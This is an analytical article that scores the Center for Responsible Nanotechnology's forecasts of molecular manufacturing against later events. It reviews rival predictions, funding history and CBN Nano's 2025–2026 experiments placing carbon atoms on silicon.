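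Jones replied in 2009, in Soft Machines' *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle*. He cited quantum simulations in which ideally capped diamond particles 1.2 and 1.4 nanometres across still rearranged at the surface. He accepted that manufacturers build computer chips in cleaner places than people use them, but pointed out that only electrical signals pass in and out of a finished chip. Nanorobots and nanofactories would have to exchange molecules with their surroundings. He also conceded that none of his objections was a proof of impossibility.

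In a comment on that post, Freitas and Merkle said that spending on their line of research had been no more than about $150,000 a year over fifteen years, compared with $1 billion a year for the US government's nanotechnology programme. They said that without more money they could produce only one or two good technical papers a year. Low funding is a fair explanation for slow progress, but it also makes CRN's dates less believable, because a field that small was not on course to produce a nanofactory by 2015 or 2020.

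The two advocates belonged to the real Nanofactory Collaboration, whose name CRN borrowed for its story about failure, and they were open about how much work remained. The collaboration's *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories* lists experiments that still had to be done. The first was to pull a single hydrogen atom off a surface, preferably diamond, by mechanical force alone. Next came adding a hydrogen atom, placing a pair of carbon atoms, and carrying out two such steps in a row at the same spot. The most urgent need was an instrument that could travel a micron and return to within 0.2 to 0.5 ångströms of its target, less than the width of an atom. Jones and his opponents therefore largely agreed about what was missing, but disagreed about whether anyone was likely to supply it. The reply to Jones did not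 predict a date.

### The dates other advocates gave

Some people who shared CRN's hopes gave dates. James Lewis, looking back for the Foresight Institute, recorded those of Drexler and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. James Von Ehr, the founder of Zyvex, gave his in an interview that Peterson excerpted in *Zyvex founder Jim Von Ehr*. The Foresight Institute's *Advanced nanofactories in twenty years?* records Freitas's comments to the *Guardian*.

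| Advocate | When he said it | Date | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | 1994 | 2004 or 2014 | Ten years if planning for a competitor to get there first, twenty if counting on the benefits |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2025 | The most likely year, with widespread use by the late 2020s |
| Von Ehr | undated | 2020 | Rudimentary systems only, and he was uncomfortable making specific predictions |
| Freitas | about 2011 | early 2030s | A twenty-year effort costing about $1 billion, if it began at once |

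Drexler called both of his figures "conservative". They are planning assumptions and are easily mistaken for predictions. A cautious person who fears a rival assumes an early date, while one waiting for a benefit assumes a late one. A later post, *Drexler's nanotech forecast*, says he made an earlier and plainer forecast in *Engines of Creation* that assemblers would arrive within thirty years, or by 2016.

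Wang gave a range of 2015 to 2023, which begins at CRN's original "likely" date and ends three years after its original "almost certainly" date.

CRN's forecasts were near the early end even of this group. In 2005 it considered molecular manufacturing likely ten years earlier than the year Kurzweil thought most probable, and Kurzweil was himself known for bold forecasts. CRN also claimed more certainty than the others. Von Ehr, whose company was trying to build such systems, expected only simple blocks at first and rudimentary machines by 2020, while CRN was almost certain that general-purpose machines would exist by then.

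### Were mainstream estimates converging on CRN's?

When Treder reported in February 2008 that CRN had moved its dates later, he added that mainstream scientists were moving theirs earlier. He wrote that their position had gone from "never" to "maybe by the end of the century", then to "not until at least 2050", and then to "perhaps around 2030 or so". He did not name a scientist, survey or publication for any of the four stages.

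The replies to his own tour, seventeen months earlier, do not support his claim. Jagadish was the only scientist who gave a range of years, which began in 2036 and which he qualified with "if at all". Price said only that it would take more than fifteen years, Binks gave no date, and Seeman spoke of a century. The National Research Council reported that most people in the field thought it was too early to make predictions. Jones, who sat on public funding panels, wrote in the discussion below his list of challenges that "very few scientists" thought the technology had "the remotest chance of working".

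Peterson had described a similar sequence in Foresight's post about the ABC article. She remembered when the most popular estimate was "huh?", then "never", then "centuries", and wondered whether the estimates were shrinking exponentially, which she labelled a joke. Treder may have had a firmer forecast in mind. The closest candidate is by Mihail Roco, a senior adviser at the US National Science Foundation, whom the Nanofactory Collaboration quotes from *Scientific American* of August 2006. Roco expected "molecular nanosystems" after 2015 to 2020, but he meant networks in which molecules serve as separate devices, and the passage does not mention factories that build general products.

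Showing that opinion had moved would have required asking comparable groups of scientists the same question at different times. Published dates are a poor substitute, because scientists who think a technology is impossible, or too early to predict, seldom give a year. Most of the dates therefore come from people who expect it to happen.

Treder's claim that fewer critics now called the technology impossible was better supported. Jones and the National Research Council both treated its feasibility as an open question, and even Seeman allowed that it might eventually be possible. But these views don't show that CRN and its allies had apparently "won the argument" over feasibility, as Treder claimed, and they are little evidence of when the technology would arrive.

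Even if mainstream scientists had settled on 2030, the date Treder offered as a sign of agreement, their estimate would have contradicted CRN's. Under the revised formula, molecular manufacturing was still almost certain by 2020 to 2025, at least five years earlier.

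## What had been built by the end of 2026

By December 2026 nobody had built a nanofactory, or even a single fabricator able to build another. Ventura (2026) wrote in *Engines of Creation at 40*, an article marking forty years since Drexler's first book, that the nanofactory "remains a long-term goal". By then researchers had an instrument that could place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on silicon. Nearly all the progress towards that instrument became public after CRN's deadlines had passed, or in the last weeks before the final one.

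### The field in 2015

The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy reviewed the subject in 2015, the year by which CRN had thought molecular manufacturing likely. It found no focused research and development anywhere, although the US government's nanotechnology programme had a budget of over $1.5 billion. Scientists had not agreed on whether the technology was possible even in principle. The organisations promoting it were tiny. The Foresight Institute had an income of $814,135 in 2013, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Freitas and Merkle worked, had $2,194.

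The reviewers interviewed five people. Drexler and Phoenix gave the shortest timelines, saying the technology might be possible within a decade if someone invested heavily and researchers agreed on a route. Neither condition was met in 2015, so their estimate gave little support to CRN's original "almost certainly" date of 2020, which CRN had stated without either condition. Jones, the Nottingham physicist Philip Moriarty and Adam Marblestone, a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, all expected the technology to take longer.

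### What became of the Nanofactory Collaboration

Freitas and Merkle's network had hoped that one successful experiment would attract substantial funding. Its experimenter was Moriarty, who had been discussing the idea with Freitas since January 2005. According to an August 2008 release from the Nanofactory Collaboration, his experiments were to begin that October. A British research council provided about $3 million over five years for him to try to build the first tools for placing carbon on diamond.

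The network remained poorly funded by the standards of experimental science. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* values the time and equipment that participants contributed at about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010. The British grant accounted for most of the increase. The page puts the ideal level at $1 million to $5 million a year, and it now describes the group's long-term goal in the past tense. Freitas and Merkle's *Nanofactory Roadmap*, a web page begun in 2006, lists three detailed development plans that they dated 2008 to 2010 but did not publish until 2025.

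In September 2026, Moriarty's group looked back on two decades of its work in *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026). The summary lists measurements of the forces between molecules, the making and breaking of single chemical bonds, and the assembly of metal clusters atom by atom, but no diamond structure.

The attempt to build with carbon continued at Nanofactory Corporation. In Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the chemist Damian Allis recalls joining the company in 2008. Canadian Bank Note Company, which makes currency and passports, bought it in 2017 and turned it into CBN Nano Technologies (CBN). Two years later the Canadian government contributed C$40 million to a C$220 million project there. In *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019), the government promised the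 world's first atomically precise manufacturing "on a commercial scale", with fraud-proof security features among the first uses. Henderson (2019), in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*, reported that the project would last five years, which would have taken it to about 2024.

### Molecules as tools

An ordinary scanning tunneling microscope detects single atoms through a tiny electric current at its metal tip. The tip is an unreliable chemical tool because researchers seldom know exactly how its last few atoms are arranged, and the arrangement can change as they work.

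CBN's researchers swapped the positions of the tip and the workpiece. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a moving silicon chip with a blunt pyramid on it. The top of the pyramid is a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres across, which serves as the workpiece. Molecules of known structure are scattered on the silicon surface facing it. When the terrace passes over one of them, the molecule acts as the sharp tip and produces an image of the terrace. A molecule can also alter a spot on the terrace, and the operators can then use another molecule to inspect that spot or alter it again.

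Each molecule has a rigid cage of carbon atoms with a germanium atom at the top, and three legs that bond to the surface below. Two more carbon atoms point up from the germanium, under a protective cap of iodine. The team first used these molecules to remove single hydrogen atoms from the terrace, and described the work in a paper released in December 2025.

1. The operators image a hydrogen-coated patch of the terrace and choose an atom.
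2. They raise the voltage until the iodine breaks off, exposing a highly reactive carbon atom.
3. They align this carbon with the chosen hydrogen and set the voltage to zero.
4. They bring the two sides 200 picometres (trillionths of a metre) closer, draw back and take another image. If nothing has changed they go 50 picometres deeper, and so on until it does.
5. The hydrogen comes away on the molecule, and a fresh molecule confirms the gap.

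Bringing the two sides together drives the reaction. At a distance, an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts keeps the hydrogen in place, but the barrier disappears as they approach, so the atom transfers even in extreme cold. The procedure worked in 27 of 28 trials. Pulling off one hydrogen atom by mechanical force was the first task on the Nanofactory Collaboration's old list of unsolved problems, though the group had preferred diamond to silicon.

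### Placing carbon and removing silicon

In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported adding material, the step that matters more for manufacturing, in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. Working at 4 K, four degrees above absolute zero, they first removed two hydrogen atoms on either side of a groove in the silicon, leaving two reactive sites. Then they pressed an uncapped molecule against these sites. Its outer carbon bonded to the silicon, and when they pulled the molecule and silicon apart, the bond between carbon and germanium broke. The pair of carbon atoms stayed behind and settled across the groove.

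The team's simulations of the whole movement predicted this outcome. Bond strength alone was not enough to predict it, because the team estimated that the bond that had to break was very slightly stronger than the bond that had to hold. The experiment showed how often the transfer goes the right way.

By repeating the step, the researchers put a second pair beside the first and then lengthened each pair into a chain of four atoms.

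| Step | Successes | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Lengthen one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Lengthen the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Multiplying these yields gives a 70% chance of completing all four steps without a failure. The most common identified fault, in nine of the 351 attempts, was that the molecule took a neighbouring hydrogen atom instead of depositing its carbon. The largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs of carbon atoms. Single pairs remained unchanged for days to weeks at 4 K.

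A third paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, June 2026), dealt with bare silicon, which has no coat of hydrogen to limit where the carbon can bond. The same molecule was far less predictable there. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead, so the researchers could seldom plan more than about five steps in a row. They then replaced the germanium atom in the cage with carbon, which forms a stronger bond to the pair above it, and shortened the legs. The new molecule removed a silicon atom every time, in 63 attempts at 4 K and 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. They used it to cut patterns of about ten atoms.

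Even with no failures in 100 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%. More importantly, changing the tool changed the reaction, so chemists can design tools for particular jobs. Allis thinks the 2026 results resolved a debate over feasibility that had lasted more than thirty years, which is right about one part of the debate. The chemist Richard Smalley had argued against Drexler that a tool could not control a reaction precisely enough, or release a reactive fragment at its destination. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic assessment on a site about preserving bodies at low temperature, concludes that both difficulties turned out to be design problems in these limited systems. It adds that the experiments "do not constitute a molecular assembler".

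### The distance still to go

These experiments come close to Phoenix's basic milestone, in which a computer controls which molecule goes where, but are nowhere near the exponential one. The tool molecules come from ordinary chemical synthesis, each is altered when used, and the microscope is vastly larger than anything it makes.

In Phoenix's 2003 nanofactory design, each fabricator makes a block 200 nanometres wide. A solid diamond block of that size would contain about 1.4 billion atoms (8 million cubic nanometres, with about 176 atoms in each). That is about 78 million times as many as in the X of 18 atoms.

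Reliability is the other measure. The error rate for placing a first carbon pair was about one in fifteen, while Phoenix had concluded that an assembler would need a rate close to one in a billion. If each step succeeds 93% of the time and nobody corrects the failures, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.93^100, or about 0.07%.

Correcting errors would greatly improve these odds. If operators could detect every failure and retry it once with the same chance of success, a step would fail for good only 0.5% of the time, and a sequence of 100 steps would succeed about 61% of the time. The inverted microscope helps with detection because it can image the site after each step. When one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, Blue and colleagues used another operation to remove it, which they called "a preliminary form of error correction". There is less evidence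 for carbon. In *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, a CBN paper from July 2026, MacLean, Savoie and colleagues showed that pulses of electrons can switch a carbon pair from one position on bare silicon to another. They suggested that further study might turn this into a way of correcting badly placed pairs. Stopping to inspect every step is practical for ten atoms, but a billion-atom part would need the whole cycle to run automatically and very fast.

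AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that manipulates individual molecules. The system could make such work less laborious, but it operates a laboratory instrument, while a nanofactory would also have to make its own tools.

### Scoring the deadlines

CRN's two formulas contain six dated statements, and all the dates have passed.

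| CRN's wording | Original date | Result | Revised date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Might exist | 2010 | Not refuted | 2010 to 2015 | Not refuted |
| Likely | 2015 | Failed | 2015 to 2020 | Failed |
| Almost certainly | 2020 | Failed | 2020 to 2025 | Failed |

The first line is only a claim that something might happen, so it cannot count as a failure, though it earns little credit. The other four statements failed even when judged by the latest date in each revised range. The last of those deadlines passed at the end of December 2025, the month in which CBN reported removing single hydrogen atoms. Even *A Goal Postponed*, CRN's own story of disappointment, was too hopeful in one respect, because its characters place carbon on diamond by 2012.

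No experiment has shown that the theory fails. The forecast originally included the condition "assuming the theory works", but CRN soon left it out, so the condition is a poor defence of the forecast.

A Brier score gives a rough idea of how costly the confidence was. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. CRN never gave numbers. As an illustrative reading of its words, take "might" as 20%, "likely" as 70% and "almost certainly" as 95%. The score for either formula is then

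(0.2² + 0.7² + 0.95²) / 3 ≈ 0.48.

Answering 50% each time would have scored 0.25, and CRN did worse than that on any reading that puts "likely" above 50% and "almost certainly" above 71%. But all three deadlines are for the same event, so the score counts one mistake three times and is weak evidence of CRN's judgement in general.

Some rival forecasts fared better. William Price told the ABC in 2006 that desktop factories would not come within fifteen years, and he was right. Phoenix's more cautious time limits, thirty years from 2002 and from 2003, have not yet expired. Kurzweil's date of 2025 and Wang's range ending in 2023 both have.

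### Why it took longer

Advocates have long blamed slow progress on a lack of money and a hostile scientific establishment. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that disagreement over feasibility and the best route was stalling progress. The funding record partly supports these explanations. For most of the period covered by CRN's forecasts, the people trying to build with carbon had less than $1 million a year, and the published successes came only after a company and a government had committed far more.

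Funding does not fully explain the slow progress, however. CBN's plan averaged C$44 million a year, several times the upper end of the Nanofactory Collaboration's ideal range. The first paper on removing hydrogen still came more than six years after the government's announcement, and the five-year project had promised commercial-scale production. The company itself was unsure of the result. Ottawa Business Journal's *Ottawa nano-tech firm lands $40M from feds to manufacture better bills* described the spending in 2019 as a way to find out whether manufacturing with atomic accuracy was possible at all.

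A shortage of funds would not excuse the forecast either. CRN had predicted that someone would pay because the rewards were so large, so if nobody did for fifteen years, that prediction was also wrong.

Jones finds the political explanation unconvincing. In Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*, written about twenty years after Kurzweil's 2005 forecast, he acknowledges that the debates of the early 2000s were bad-tempered. But he argues that no group of senior scientists controls research, and that proving a Nobel laureate wrong is a good way to make a career. The quarrel was also mainly American, and he asks why China would not have built the technology by now if it were easy. Public funding from Britain and Canada supports his point that American opposition did not bind everyone. His argument is weaker against the subtler complaint that young scientists everywhere avoid a subject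 with few jobs and uncertain results. Jones himself told Open Philanthropy that ambitious, uncertain projects have trouble getting funded.

He finds more truth in the view that Drexler's followers underestimated the practical difficulties, and he sees little progress on the six challenges he set out in 2005. He does not discuss CBN's experiments. They bear mainly on the sixth challenge, the lack of a route from existing tools to a first machine, and supply a few early steps of one. They barely address the other five, because the team built no gears, bearings, motors or valves, and worked in a vacuum at temperatures where atoms hardly vibrate. Practical difficulty is the best-supported explanation because it accounts for both the years without results and the slow pace after the work was funded.

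Jones's deeper explanation, which extends his 2005 argument about cells, is that the design was based on the wrong lesson from biology. He points out that researchers who learned from how cells work have produced working molecular motors and programmable DNA structures, while the mechanical approach stalled.

The evidence on this is mixed. CBN has shown that rigid tools can carry out controlled chemistry under cold, dry conditions, so the mechanical approach is not wrong in principle. But nobody has built a rigid machine to test whether it can run at useful speeds and temperatures. The biological route has not led to a nanofactory either, although Drexler himself told Open Philanthropy that he thought it was the more promising way to begin. A poor choice of design may have slowed progress, but the alternative Jones prefers would not have met CRN's deadlines.
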